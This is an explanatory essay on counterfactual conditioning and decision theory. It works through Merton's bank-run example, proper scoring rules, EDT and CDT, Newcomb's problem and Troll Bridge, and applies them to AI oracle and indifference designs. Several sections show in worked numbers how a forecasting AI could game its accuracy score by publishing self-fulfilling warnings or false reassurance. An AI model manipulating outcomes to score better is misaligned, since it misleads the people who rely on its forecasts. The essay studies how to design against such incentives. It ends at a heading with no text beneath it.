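# Counterfactual conditioning in decision theory: when an agent can be made to ignore some consequences of its choices

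## The question and the tools needed to state it

Counterfactual conditioning is a way of making an agent choose as if something it believes were false. In decision theory, an agent is anything that selects among options, whether a person, a firm or a computer program. It normally considers every way its choice can affect the outcomes it is rewarded for. Sometimes the people who set the rewards want it to ignore one of these effects, so they have it evaluate its options as if, for instance, nobody would read its answer or nobody would ever press a certain switch. The idea draws on the philosophy of rational choice and the statistics of forecasting, and since the 2010s AI safety researchers have turned it into several concrete designs.

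Bank runs are a convenient example. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, the sociologist Robert K. Merton (1948) tells a parable about the Last National Bank, which is solvent but fails in 1932 because a rumour of insolvency leads its depositors to withdraw their money all at once. Merton observed that predicting a bank's collapse can cause it, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet doesn't affect the comet's orbit. Whoever predicted the collapse will then cite it as proof of having been right.

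Now suppose a professional forecaster takes the place of the rumour. Each morning it publishes the probability of a run on the bank that day, and each evening its employer pays it according to how close the figure came to what happened. One morning a few more customers than usual stand at the counter. The forecaster puts the chance of a run at 20% if nobody reads its forecast. Depositors ignore any published figure up to 50%, but they treat a higher one as a warning, which raises the chance of a run to 92%. (The numbers are invented, and the rest of the discussion uses them too.) Can the employer get the forecaster to answer 20%, as if its warning had no effect, even though the forecaster knows that it has one?

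*The prize in economic sciences 2022* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2022) points to government deposit insurance as another way to deal with bank runs. Insurance gives depositors less reason to react to a rumour, which weakens the link between a warning and a run. The designs discussed here leave that link in place and change only what the forecaster gains from it.

### Expected utility and conditional probability

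Utility is a number that measures how much an agent wants an outcome. The expected utility of an option is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student deciding whether to study for an exam. Passing has utility 1 if the student studied and 5 if not. Failing has utility −8 if the student studied and −2 if not. The student expects to pass with probability 0.9 after studying and 0.2 otherwise. Studying therefore has expected utility 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and not studying has 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so the student should study.

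An agent ignores a consequence when it holds the probability of that consequence fixed while comparing options that would in fact change it. Suppose the student forgets that studying affects the result and uses one probability of passing, say 0.5, for both options. Studying then has an expected value of −3.5, and not studying has 1.5. Any other shared probability gives the same ranking, because not studying is better by 4 units if the student passes and by 6 if the student fails. This is a mistake for the student, but it is what the employer wants from the forecaster, provided that the employer can choose which probability stays fixed and at what value.

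The student's sum uses conditional probabilities, namely the probability of passing given that the student studies and the probability of passing given that the student does not. The probability of x given a, written P(x | a), is the probability that x and a are both true, divided by the probability of a. Suppose a forecaster assesses 100 banks and seals its warnings in an envelope. It warns about 20 of the banks, and 8 of those suffer a run. Of the other 80, 2 suffer a run. Then P(run | warning) = 0.08 / 0.20 = 0.4, and P(run | no warning) = 0.02 / 0.80 = 0.025. A run is sixteen times as probable given a warning as given no warning, so anyone who learned whether the forecaster had warned about a bank should revise their estimate of a run accordingly.

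### Causes, common causes and policies

Nobody read the sealed warnings, so they cannot have caused anything, yet runs often follow them. The breakdown below gives a reason for this.

| | Banks warned about | Runs among them | Banks not warned about | Runs among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad loans | 16 | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Sound loans | 4 | 0 | 76 | 0 |

Among banks with bad loans, half suffer a run whether or not the forecaster warned, while no sound banks do. Bad loans prompt both the forecaster to warn and depositors to flee. Statisticians would call bad loans a common cause, meaning a factor that makes two things go together although neither produces the other. The textbook's example is the hypothesis, which tobacco companies promoted in the 1950s, that a single gene disposes people both to smoke and to develop cancer.

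In real cases, a common cause can be very hard to distinguish from a self-fulfilling prophecy. Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, proposed a counterfactual test: had people believed something different, would the outcome have been different? For Merton's bank the answer is yes. But some banks fail because they are insolvent, and depositors who withdraw on hearing this are responding to a fact. Biggs reported that economic historians check whether a bank's earlier finances and outside shocks predict its failure, and treat a self-fulfilling panic as a plausible explanation for whatever these leave unexplained.

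A causal graph distinguishes such possibilities. It is a diagram with one node for each variable and an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. For the sealed warnings, the graph has arrows from bad loans to both the warning and the run, but no path along the arrows from the warning to the run. Publication adds the path warning → panic → run. If a published warning starts a panic with probability 0.9, a panic always ends in a run, and the chance of a run without a panic stays at 0.2, then the chance of a run after a warning is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.92, the figure assumed at the start.

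Evidential decision theory (EDT) and causal decision theory (CDT) disagree about whether an agent should count an association like the one in the envelopes as a reason for acting. The forecaster's problem arises however that dispute is resolved, because its published warning is both evidence of a run and a cause of one.

Adding the forecaster's pay to the graph helps locate the problem. The pay depends on the published figure and on whether a run occurred, so the figure affects the pay both directly and through panic and the run. The employer needs the direct arrow, because without it the forecaster would earn nothing for accuracy, but would like the forecaster to disregard the longer route. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (2019) uses graphs of this type, with extra nodes for decisions and rewards, to show where a question-answering system acquires an incentive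 to make self-fulfilling prophecies.

When an agent acts more than once, as most do, the theory compares policies rather than single acts. A policy is a rule that fixes what the agent does after any history of observations and actions, possibly by a random draw. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) use this definition in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*. Suppose that extra customers appear at the counter one morning in ten, and that on all other mornings the chance of a run is 1%. Under the policy "never warn", the overall chance of a run is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 2.9%. Under the policy "warn whenever there are extra customers", it is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.92 = 10.1%. The forecaster can affect the bank only through its forecasts, but warning on those mornings still more than triples the chance of a run.

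### Scoring a forecast

The employer needs a formula for "how close the figure came". The usual choice is a proper scoring rule. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) defines this as a function of the true value F and the report o, where the function's expectation is highest when o equals the expected value of F. A forecaster paid by such a rule earns the most on average by reporting the value it expects.

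The squared-error rule, which pays −(F − o)², has this property, and the proof is short. Write m for the expectation of F. Then

(F − o)² = (F − m)² + 2(F − m)(m − o) + (m − o)².

Take the average over everything that might happen. The middle term vanishes, because F − m averages to zero. The first term becomes the variance of F, a measure of how unpredictable F is. What remains is

expected squared error = variance of F + (m − o)².

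The report o appears only in the second term, which is smallest, at zero, when o = m. For a run, let F be 1 if it happens and 0 if it does not, so m is its probability. This version is called the Brier score. If the probability of a run is 20%, an honest report has an expected error of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, while a report of 50% has an expected error of 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) gives the same score for an unskilled forecaster who answers 50% to everything.

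The proof assumes that the variance and m do not change when o changes. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025), in *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, found the assumption in a 1956 paper by McCarthy, which states explicitly that the forecaster cannot influence the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, also make the reward for honesty depend on this assumption. A forecaster whose warnings start panics violates it, which greatly changes the forecaster's incentives.

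| Report | Expected error if sealed | Expected error if published |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 92% | 0.68 | 0.07 |

Of these reports, 92% has the worst expected score if it stays in a sealed envelope but the best if it is published, because the warning makes the day's outcome far easier to predict. The variance falls from 0.16 to about 0.07, and the forecaster's expected score improves by the difference, so it has a reason to publish 92% even if it doesn't wish the bank any harm.

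The forecaster doesn't have to lie, either. After the warning, the chance of a run is 92%, so the report is a fixed point, a prediction that is accurate once its own effect is counted. The report of 20% is also a fixed point, so an employer who demands only accuracy gives the forecaster no reason to prefer the report that leaves the bank more likely to survive.

If depositors responded differently, the forecaster would be tempted to misreport in a different way. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) considers a smooth response, in which the true chance p moves towards the published figure q and becomes αq + (1 − α)p, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly the forecast sways the public. With p = 0.2 and α = 0.8, publishing 0% lowers the chance of a run to 4% and gives an expected error of 0.04, compared with 0.16 for the honest 20%. The forecaster therefore does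 better by giving false reassurance. This makes the bank safer, but the employer still doesn't learn p, which is what it was paying to find out.

People sometimes want a forecast to have effects. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks a question-answering AI system to identify future risks wants the predictions to help people prevent those risks, and so to be self-defeating. A forecaster that scores well only when its warnings come true is badly suited to that job. One that reports what would happen if nobody heard the warning lets readers prevent the harm without making the forecast wrong.

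Developers already use these rules to train language models. *AlphaBet* (2026) uses the negative Brier score as the main reward for models that forecast events. *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026) compares several proper rules under one training setup, on the grounds that rules with the same ideal answer can still lead a model to learn different things from a limited sample. *AlphaBet* trains on questions whose outcomes are already known, so no forecast made in training can change the event it is about, and McCarthy's assumption holds. That assumption may fail once people read the model's forecasts and act on them.

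### Not knowing, not weighing, preserving

"Ignoring" the effect of a warning can mean at least three things, and people often confuse them. The easiest way to distinguish them is to imagine three forecasters.

An ignorant forecaster does not know that anyone reads its figures. In its model of the world, warnings cannot cause panic, so it expects a 20% chance of a run whatever it publishes, and it publishes 20%.

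An indifferent forecaster has all the information, including the 92% figure, but it compares possible reports using the chance that a run would happen if nobody read them. It therefore also publishes 20%.

A protective forecaster also accounts for how its forecast affects the chance of a run, but it wants the bank to survive. Its loss is the squared error, plus 1 if there is a run. Its expected loss is 0.07 + 0.92 = 0.99 if it publishes 92% and 0.16 + 0.20 = 0.36 if it publishes 20%, so it too publishes 20%.

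On the morning in question nobody could tell the three apart by their forecasts. Other questions and other depositors would reveal the difference.

| Forecaster | Chance of a run it expects after publishing 92% | Shades its figure when that would calm depositors? |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | 20% | No |
| Indifferent | 92% | No |
| Protective | 92% | Yes |

It is hard to keep a forecaster ignorant of its influence, because once it has seen several of its warnings end in runs, it will work out the connection unless someone hides the evidence. Not knowing how depositors react will also make it wrong about many other things. Protection requires the employer to say what deserves protecting and how much accuracy to give up for it, and the published figure is no longer an estimate of the risk. For example, with the suggestible depositors of the drift formula, the protective forecaster would announce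 0%.

Counterfactual conditioning concerns the indifferent forecaster, which knows of a consequence but gives it no weight. Armstrong and O'Rourke's work on indifference assumes throughout that the agent knows and uses the true model of its world. One of their stated goals is for the agent to behave, despite this knowledge, as if a particular event would never happen. They distinguish this from corrigibility, a more ambitious property where the agent actively helps the people correcting it, and leave corrigibility to further research. More recently, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose a version of the idea in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. Their system would forecast the downstream effects of its own outputs while having no stake in which effects occur. They support the proposal with a theoretical argument, including a proof under stated assumptions, rather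 than experiments with a trained system.

This indifference covers only one route, from the forecaster's published figure through panic to the run. The forecaster still cares whether a run happens, because its pay depends on that. If it could also telephone depositors, it would have the old motive to make the day predictable by calling them, and the employer would have to deal with that route separately.

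## Conditioning on an act and intervening on it

The student who wondered whether to study weighted each outcome by its probability given the act. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey built a general theory on this procedure in *The Logic of Decision* (1965), and his formula is the standard statement of EDT:

V(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o).

The sum runs over the possible outcomes o, and U(o) is the utility of each. V(a) measures how pleased the agent would be to learn that it had done a. Jeffrey thought that preferring an act is the same as preferring the news of it, because "you make the news" (quoted in Gallow, *The Causal Decision Theorist's Guide to Managing the News*). The formula doesn't mention causes, which its defenders count as an advantage because philosophers understand conditional probability much better than causation.

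Critics reply that P(o | a) mixes what an act causes with what it is merely a sign of. Allan Gibbard and William Harper (1978) separated the two by replacing P(o | a) with the probability of a counterfactual conditional, that o would result if the agent were to do a. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* illustrates the difference with the supposition that Nazi Germany had nuclear weapons in 1944. If we add this to what else we know, including that Hitler never used such weapons, we conclude that something must have stopped him, perhaps sabotage. If we instead ask what would have happened, we imagine a world like ours up to 1944 and consider how it would continue with the weapons, and we conclude that he probably would have used them. EDT evaluates acts by the first kind of supposition and CDT by the second.

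David Lewis (1981) reached a similar result without conditionals. He divided the possibilities into what he called dependency hypotheses. Each is a complete account of how the outcomes do and do not depend causally on what the agent does now, as Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, explains. Writing K for such a hypothesis, the causal expected utility of an act is

U(a) = Σ P(K) × U(K and a).

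The weights P(K) are the same for every act, so when an agent compares its options, CDT already requires it to hold fixed the probabilities of whatever its act cannot influence.

### Cutting the arrows

The computer scientist Judea Pearl gave a third version, which works on causal graphs and is the easiest to calculate with. The sealed warnings about 100 banks show how. In that graph, bad loans cause both the warning and the run, so the probability of any combination is a product with one factor for each variable:

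P(loans, warning, run) = P(loans) × P(warning | loans) × P(run | loans).

Now suppose that someone puts a warning into the envelope without looking at the bank's books. The arrow from loans to warning no longer describes how the warning got there, so we delete it, along with its factor, P(warning | loans). We then set the warning to "yes" and leave everything else alone. What remains is P(loans) × P(run | loans). Adding up the cases of bad and sound loans, with the figures from the earlier breakdown, gives

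P(run | do(warning)) = 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0 = 0.10.

The same steps give 0.10 for do(no warning). The conditional probabilities were 0.4 and 0.025. The whole difference arises because conditioning on a warning raises the probability of bad loans from 20% to 80%, while intervening leaves it at 20%.

The notation P(x | do(a)) can mislead. Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, warns that do(a) is not an event in the original probability distribution, so nobody can condition on it in the ordinary sense. P(x | do(a)) is instead the probability of x in the distribution that the surgery produces. Most philosophers nevertheless treat the versions of CDT as equivalent, although Vassend notes that Pearl is less sure.

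Gallow's way of writing the two theories shows when they agree. Let K now stand for everything that is not causally downstream of the act, and C for everything that is. Then

EDT: V(a) = Σ P(K | a) × Σ P(C | K, a) × U(K, C, a)

CDT: U(a) = Σ P(K) × Σ P(C | K, a) × U(K, C, a).

The formulas differ only in the weight on K, so P(x | a) equals P(x | do(a)) whenever learning of the act would give the agent no new information about the upstream factors that matter for x. This is the case if a coin toss decides the act, or if the agent already knows the common cause, which for the sealed warnings is the state of the bank's loans. The two probabilities can also be equal by accident, if several differences cancel out.

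The forecaster at the bank also satisfies this condition. It has already seen the extra customers at the counter, and its figure depends on nothing else that bears on the bank. Publishing 92% therefore gives it no further information about the loans, and the chance of a run is 92% whether it conditions on publishing that figure or intervenes to publish it. EDT and CDT both favour publishing 92%. The employer gains nothing by switching from one theory to the other, because the employer wants the forecaster to hold fixed something that publishing can change, and CDT holds fixed only what the act cannot change.

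### Newcomb's problem

The two theories lead to different choices in a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent can take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A predictor has already guessed the choice. It put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it guessed that the agent would take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. Its guesses are right 99% of the time, whichever choice people make.

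| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

If utility is proportional to money, Jeffrey's formula gives

one box: 0.99 × 1,000,000 + 0.01 × 0 = 990,000

two boxes: 0.01 × 1,001,000 + 0.99 × 1,000 = 11,000.

At 99% accuracy, EDT favours taking one box by a wide margin. With these prizes, it favours one box whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

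For CDT, the contents of the box are upstream of the choice. Let p be the agent's probability that the box is full. One box is then worth 1,000,000p, and two boxes are worth 1,000,000p + 1,000. The second is $1,000 better whatever p is. The value of p may still depend on what the agent expects itself to do. If b is its probability of taking both boxes, then p = 0.99 − 0.98b, and the causal expected utilities are

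one box: 990,000 − 980,000b

two boxes: 991,000 − 980,000b.

As an agent's confidence (b) that it will take both boxes rises, the value it expects from each option falls by the same amount, so the gap between them stays at $1,000. Gallow uses calculations like these to show that EDT instead compares the value of taking one box when b = 0 ($990,000) with the value of taking two when b = 1 ($11,000). EDT therefore attributes to the choice a difference that the predictor made earlier.

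One-boxers point out that people who took one box nearly always left with a million, while people who took both nearly always left with a thousand. The textbook's reply is a comparison with air travel. Business-class passengers are richer on average than economy passengers, but buying a business-class ticket makes nobody rich. On this view, two-boxers did the best they could with poor options. Nozick had earlier given another argument for taking both boxes. A friend who could see into the opaque box and wanted the agent to do well would advise taking both, whatever she saw. The agent knows this in advance, so it can follow the advice without having such a friend. I think this argument is harder to answer than the first, but some philosophers still find one-boxing obviously right.

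### The smoking lesion and the tickle defence

The case of a supposed gene for smoking and cancer has the same structure but no predictor. (Philosophers often replace the gene with a lesion.) In a group of 100 people, 50 carry the gene. Every carrier gets cancer and nobody else does. Forty carriers and ten non-carriers smoke. Smoking has no effect on anyone's health. The textbook gives smoking a utility of 1 and cancer a utility of −10, so smoking with cancer has a utility of −9.

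Among the 50 smokers, 40 have the gene, so P(cancer | smoke) = 0.8. Among the 50 non-smokers, 10 have it, so P(cancer | abstain) = 0.2. EDT, applied to these figures, gives

smoke: 0.8 × (−9) + 0.2 × 1 = −7

abstain: 0.2 × (−10) + 0.8 × 0 = −2.

We delete the arrow from the gene to smoking to calculate the causal expected utilities. The chance of cancer is then 0.5 whether or not the agent smokes, so the expected utility of smoking is 0.5 × (−9) + 0.5 × 1 = −4 and that of abstaining is −5. CDT favours smoking by 1, which is the utility of the pleasure it gives. Few people want to defend the evidential answer here, since abstaining gives up that pleasure and protects nobody.

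Defenders of EDT usually deny that the theory has this consequence. Ellery Eells argued in the early 1980s that a gene can influence a deliberate choice only through the chooser's beliefs and desires. Suppose that carriers feel a craving to smoke, a "tickle", and nobody else does. Someone who notices the craving already knows that she has the gene. She is certain to get cancer whether she smokes or not, so she compares −9 for smoking with −10 for not smoking. Someone without the craving compares 1 with 0. Both do better by smoking, which is what EDT now recommends.

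Khan sets the argument out formally. Let T be a full description of the agent's beliefs and desires and G the presence of the common cause. If G affects the act only through T, then

P(a | T, G) = P(a | T, not G).

Independence is symmetric, so an agent that knows T learns nothing about the gene G by conditioning on its act. Eells applied the same reasoning to Newcomb's problem, where it leads EDT to recommend taking both boxes. In Vassend's terms, sophisticated versions of EDT imitate CDT by holding fixed whatever confounds the link between act and outcome.

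Gallow gives three reasons to doubt that agents often know enough for this to work. People may lack introspective access to their own probabilities and desires. Even with that access, they may not know how those states will produce a choice. And some people choose without reflecting at all, so they learn nothing from deliberation that could break the correlation, yet EDT still classes their choice as rational or irrational.

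*Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a post by Abram Demski, raises a different objection to the original case. If everyone in the population follows EDT and so abstains, smoking can't be correlated with the lesion, as the case assumes it is. To fix this, Demski uses robots that calculate with their own utilities but can't inspect them. Smoking is worth 10 to half of the robots and -1 to the other half. A hunter destroys every smoke-loving robot, whether or not it smokes, and being destroyed is worth -100 to the robot. A smoke-lover that follows CDT smokes and gains 10, while one that follows EDT hardly ever smokes, because smoking would be evidence that it is a smoke-lover and will be destroyed.

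A reader's reply to the post gave a version that reverses the advantage. A smoke-lover gains 10 from smoking if the hunter is going to destroy it and loses 90 otherwise, and other robots never want to smoke. At even odds, the causal expected value of smoking is −40, so CDT rejects it. But only smoke-lovers would smoke, and the hunter destroys all of them, so a robot that conditions on smoking expects to gain 10. Demski allowed that his conclusion might depend on the particular kind of self-ignorance he had built in. He suggested more generally that the theories would agree for an ideal agent able to condition on every input to its decision, and that CDT corrects the errors of agents that can't.

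### Whether the act is an intervention

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), argued that much of the debate between causal and evidential decision theorists is misplaced, because the two sides differ partly over how an agent should picture its own choice. They distinguished conditioning on an event E from conditioning on an event I, where I is an action to bring E about. In a causal graph, I can be a node with an arrow into the act and no arrows into itself, which overrides the act's usual causes whenever it occurs. Ordinary conditioning on I then gives the same probabilities as graph surgery. Two agents could both maximise conditional expected utility and still disagree about Newcomb's problem, because one conditions on E and the other on I.

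An agent that regards its choice as an intervention believes that the choice does not come from the traits the predictor examined. The choice is then no evidence about what is in the opaque box, so the agent takes both boxes. An agent that thinks its choice does come from those traits has no grounds for deleting the arrow from them to its choice, and conditioning leads it to take one box. Suppose an agent is unsure, and gives probability t to its choice being an intervention, whichever choice it makes. Its probability that the opaque box is full is then higher by 0.98 × (1 − t) conditional on taking one box than conditional on taking both. Taking one box has the higher conditional expectation as long as that difference exceeds 0.001, so the agent would have to be about 99.9% sure that its choice was an intervention before conditioning favoured taking both.

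Hitchcock (2016) revisited the proposal, including its conclusion that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions, and extended the graphs to "exotic" problems with crystal balls and time travellers. Neither work has settled the matter, because someone can accept all of the mathematics and still ask whether human choices, or a program's outputs, are interventions in the required sense. For trained AI systems, that is partly an empirical question about how they treat their own outputs.

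### Managing the news

Lewis thought that EDT gives bad advice in Newcomb's problem because it recommends an irrational policy of managing the news. He wrote that it "commends the ostrich as rational", since the one-boxer, like the ostrich, arranges to receive good news without making anything better.

Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, agree with the charge but think Lewis chose the wrong case to support it. The right answer to Newcomb's problem is still in dispute, and other theories recommend one-boxing without treating the choice as news, so one-boxing alone does not show that a theory is guilty of the charge. Functional decision theory, for example, evaluates each option by what would happen if the agent's decision procedure selected it. If the predictor's guess depends on that same procedure, the guess would vary with the procedure's output.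 The formula is the same as in causal decision theory, but the two theories differ over what counts as an effect of the decision.

In their own case, captors toss a fair coin and will free a prisoner, John, if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. A light flashes in his cell over two rounds. It is green with 90% probability after heads and red with 90% probability after tails. Whenever he sees red, he may pay $1 to rig the light so that any later flash is also red, and afterwards the captors erase his memory of the round. He now sees red, and he knows that he will always make the same decision when he does.

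If he doesn't pay, he should think torture 90% likely. If he does pay, either both lights are red or a green one came first. If both are red, the second was rigged and gives him no evidence, so the chance of torture is 90%. If a green one came first, the green and the red cancel out, and the chance is 50%. Since he can't tell which case he is in, his probability of torture given that he pays is between 50% and 90%. EDT therefore favours paying, provided that he cares enough about torture relative to a dollar. But the coin has already landed, no later decision depends on the light, and the dollar buys only a less informative signal, so CDT and functional decision theory both favour keeping the dollar.

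EDT also favours paying to stay ignorant in a version of Newcomb's problem where the agent can pay to stop someone from revealing what is in the opaque box. If the agent knew the contents, it would take both boxes, and the predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the box empty. Unlike John's dollar, this payment at least prevents a later choice that the agent now expects to regret.

Isaacs and Levinstein acknowledge a weakness in the example. It depends on how a person should reason after losing track of which round he is in, and philosophers disagree about that. On one view, when John sees red now, he learns only that he sees red at least once, and then paying no longer lowers his probability of torture. Isaacs and Levinstein also offer a version with twins instead of memory loss, but it still depends on uncertainty about one's own position. I think the case strongly illustrates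 Lewis's charge but does not prove it on every theory of evidence.

Gallow, a causalist, accepts the charge against EDT but argues that CDT ignores too much news. His example adapts "Death in Damascus". A traveller must go to Aleppo or Damascus, and Death is waiting in the city he predicted the traveller would choose. Survival is worth 10. Death is in Damascus with probability 90% if the traveller goes there, and in Aleppo with probability 60% if the traveller goes there. Let q be the traveller's probability of choosing Aleppo. Going to Aleppo then has a causal expected utility of 9 − 5q, and going to Damascus has 1 + 5q. CDT therefore recommends Aleppo when q is below 0.8 and Damascus when q is above 0.8, so a traveller who starts to follow either recommendation soon receives the other one.

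Gallow's remedy is to disregard news about how good the world already is and count only news about how much the act improves on its alternative. Given that the traveller goes to Aleppo, Aleppo is worth 4 and Damascus would have been worth 6, a shortfall of 2. Given Damascus, the figures are 1 and 9, a shortfall of 8. Aleppo has the smaller shortfall, so the traveller should go there, whatever the value of q. In Newcomb's problem, the second box adds $1,000 whether we suppose the agent takes one box or two, so Gallow's theory still favours taking both. Gallow admits that in some unusual decisions with more than two options, his theory favours an act that does worse than some alternative in every possible state of the world.

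### Acts the agent is sure it will not perform

If an agent is certain that it won't do a, then P(a) is zero, the ratio that defines P(o | a) becomes 0/0, and Jeffrey's formula leaves the act's value undefined. This is awkward, because an agent often has to know what an option would lead to in order to be sure of rejecting it. If our forecaster were certain of never publishing 92%, it could not use the formula to explain why. The causal sum is still defined, because surgery removes the factor for the act's probability and leaves a sum that needs only a model of how the world would respond to the act.

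Demski's post *Troll Bridge* describes some repairs. The "chicken rule" makes an agent perform any act to which it assigns probability zero, so it can never be certain that it will avoid an act. Random exploration makes the agent try every act occasionally, which also gives it experience from which to estimate its conditional expectations. A less drastic option, from philosophy, is to treat conditional probability as basic and use the ratio only where the denominator isn't zero. The agent then needs another basis for the remaining conditional probabilities, and a causal model is an obvious candidate.

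Philosophers also dispute whether an agent that is still deliberating should assign probabilities to its own acts. The usual argument against doing so is that the agent could make almost any bet on its own choice come out right, so its odds would reflect its intentions rather than its evidence. James Joyce, a leading causalist whom Gallow quotes, holds that deliberating agents may have such probabilities but can readjust them at will and need not match them to the evidence about what they will do. Brian Skyrms uses these probabilities to model deliberation itself. In his model, as Khan describes it, the agent's probability of an act rises while that act has the higher expected utility, the new probability changes the agent's view of the world, and the process repeats until neither changes. Isaacs and Levinstein point out that some formulations of CDT don't use act probabilities.

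An example from Vassend suggests why it matters whether an agent conditions on an act or intervenes on it. A computer works well except for an occasional freeze, and its owner knows nothing about repairs. Leaving it alone won't change how likely it is to work, while any attempt to fix it will probably make it worse. These two claims seem compatible. But if the acts have probabilities, the owner's overall probability that the computer will work is an average of its probabilities given each act, so one of these cannot equal the average while all the others fall below it. Vassend argues that EDT therefore cannot express the owner's reasoning, while CDT can, because probabilities after an intervention don't have to average to the overall probability. An evidentialist could reply that EDT still ranks leaving the computer alone first, which is true, but the ranking leaves out the claim that doing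 nothing makes no difference.

### Demski's bet and the bridge

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski argues that an agent that assigns probabilities to its acts can be exploited if its causal and evidential expectations diverge. He claims that any such agent will accept a Dutch book, a series of bets on which it is certain to lose money.

Suppose that a causal agent facing Newcomb's problem thinks, just before choosing, that it is equally likely to take one box or two. It therefore gives a probability of one half to the opaque box being full. A bookmaker offers it a contract that is void if the agent takes both boxes. If the agent takes one, the contract pays it $500 when the box is full and costs it $500 when the box is empty. The agent hasn't decided yet, so it values the contract using its ordinary beliefs. There is a 50% chance that the contract applies, and if it applies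 the box is 99% likely to be full. The contract is therefore worth 0.5 × (0.99 × 500 − 0.01 × 500) = $245 to the agent, which willingly buys it for $20.

As the agent makes its choice, the bookmaker offers to buy the contract back for $10. The agent now evaluates its options causally. If it took one box, the chance of a full box would still be one half, so the contract would be worth nothing. If it took both, the contract would be void. Selling looks better in either case, so the agent sells and ends up $10 poorer, though it has learned nothing since buying the contract. The bookmaker can do this without knowing anything the agent doesn't.

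An agent that foresees the resale can avoid the loss by refusing the first offer, although it then turns down a contract that it considers favourable. An agent that is certain it will take both boxes gives the contract no value and never buys it, and an agent that assigns no probabilities to its own acts cannot calculate the contract's expected value. The argument therefore covers only acts to which the agent assigns positive probability. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) makes a related argument with two scenarios. One is also a Dutch book over time. In the other, an agent that follows CDT loses money in expectation on a single choice, so foreseeing a resale does not help.

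An employer who makes a forecaster indifferent to panics deliberately creates a similar gap between the 92% that the forecaster believes and the 20% it uses to compare its reports. Demski's trick would work if the forecaster valued the same side bet using its beliefs at one moment and the fixed 20% at the next. Valuing all side bets using its beliefs would protect the forecaster, but the employer would then have to make sure that none of those bets restored its motive to cause a run.

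Because of a puzzle whose results he credits to Sam Eisenstat, Demski did not conclude that everyone should adopt EDT. In the puzzle, an agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely has utility 10 and staying put has utility 0, but if the agent crosses for a foolish reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10. In the probabilistic version, the agent follows EDT together with the chicken rule, and crossing counts as foolish only if the chicken rule caused it. The agent can also reason about its own program and assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove.

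Suppose the agent could prove the sentence "if I cross, I get −10". It would then expect −10 from crossing, and only the chicken rule could make it cross. In that case the troll would blow up the bridge, and crossing would yield −10. So the agent has shown that if the sentence is provable, it is true. A theorem of the logician Martin Löb says that whenever a formal system of this kind proves that a sentence is true if provable, it also proves the sentence. The agent therefore becomes certain that crossing yields −10, and it stays where it is. It would stay even if the explosion lowered its payoff by only a millionth of a unit, and however unlikely it had thought the explosion beforehand. Yet an agent that crossed because it expected crossing to go well would have been safe.

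Some readers found the agent's reasoning sane, and Demski conceded that it isn't obviously pathological. He answered with an analogy: a chess player who wants to know whether a move is bad has to work out what follows from it, without first assuming that only a madman would make it. The evidential agent can't evaluate crossing this way, because when it supposes that it crosses, it also concludes that it has malfunctioned.

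CDT, in the broad sense of any theory with separate counterfactuals, can avoid the trap, because a proof that crossing implies disaster does not force the counterfactual expectation down to −10. Demski proposes that counterfactual expectations should match conditional ones in situations the agent really faces, so that the bookmaker cannot exploit the agent. The agent should not calculate its counterfactual expectations from its conditional ones, however, so the two can still differ inside a hypothetical proof. An agent that expects 10 from crossing on both measures would cross. Demski's proposal, published in April 2021, did not include a worked-out theory that guarantees that the two expectations match in real situations.

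## Rewarding an agent only when a chosen event occurs

Switching the forecaster from one decision theory to the other did not help its employer, because both theories take into account the panic that a published warning causes. The employer can instead change how it pays the forecaster. It picks an event E, such as a die landing on six, and pays for accuracy only if E occurs. Otherwise the forecaster gets a fixed amount, which for now is zero.

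Let r(a) be the average reward the agent would get from an act a if E occurred. The expected reward of the act is then

V(a) = P(E | a) × r(a) + P(not E | a) × 0 = P(E | a) × r(a).

Suppose that P(E | a) has the same value, p, for every act. Then V(a) = p × r(a), so the act with the highest r(a) also has the highest V(a). Since r(a) is what the agent would expect from the act if it were certain of E, the agent ranks its acts as if E were sure to occur, however unlikely it thinks E is. With the die, an act that scores 0.9 after a six is worth 0.15 and one that scores 0.8 is worth about 0.13, so the agent prefers the first, as it would if it were certain of a six.

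*Utility vs Probability*, a post on controlling AI systems, shows that changing an agent's utility can have the same effect on its behaviour as changing its beliefs. This avoids having to convince the agent that E will occur. The post warns that false beliefs are dangerous to give an AI, partly because they may not last. When an agent compares two acts, it multiplies the difference they make if E occurs by the probability of E, does the same for the case where E doesn't occur, and adds the results. Doubling the first difference therefore has the same effect on its choice as doubling the odds of E. In the extreme case, the agent gets a fixed utility whenever E doesn't occur, so the second difference is zero and the agent acts as if E were certain.

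### Riggable and unriggable events

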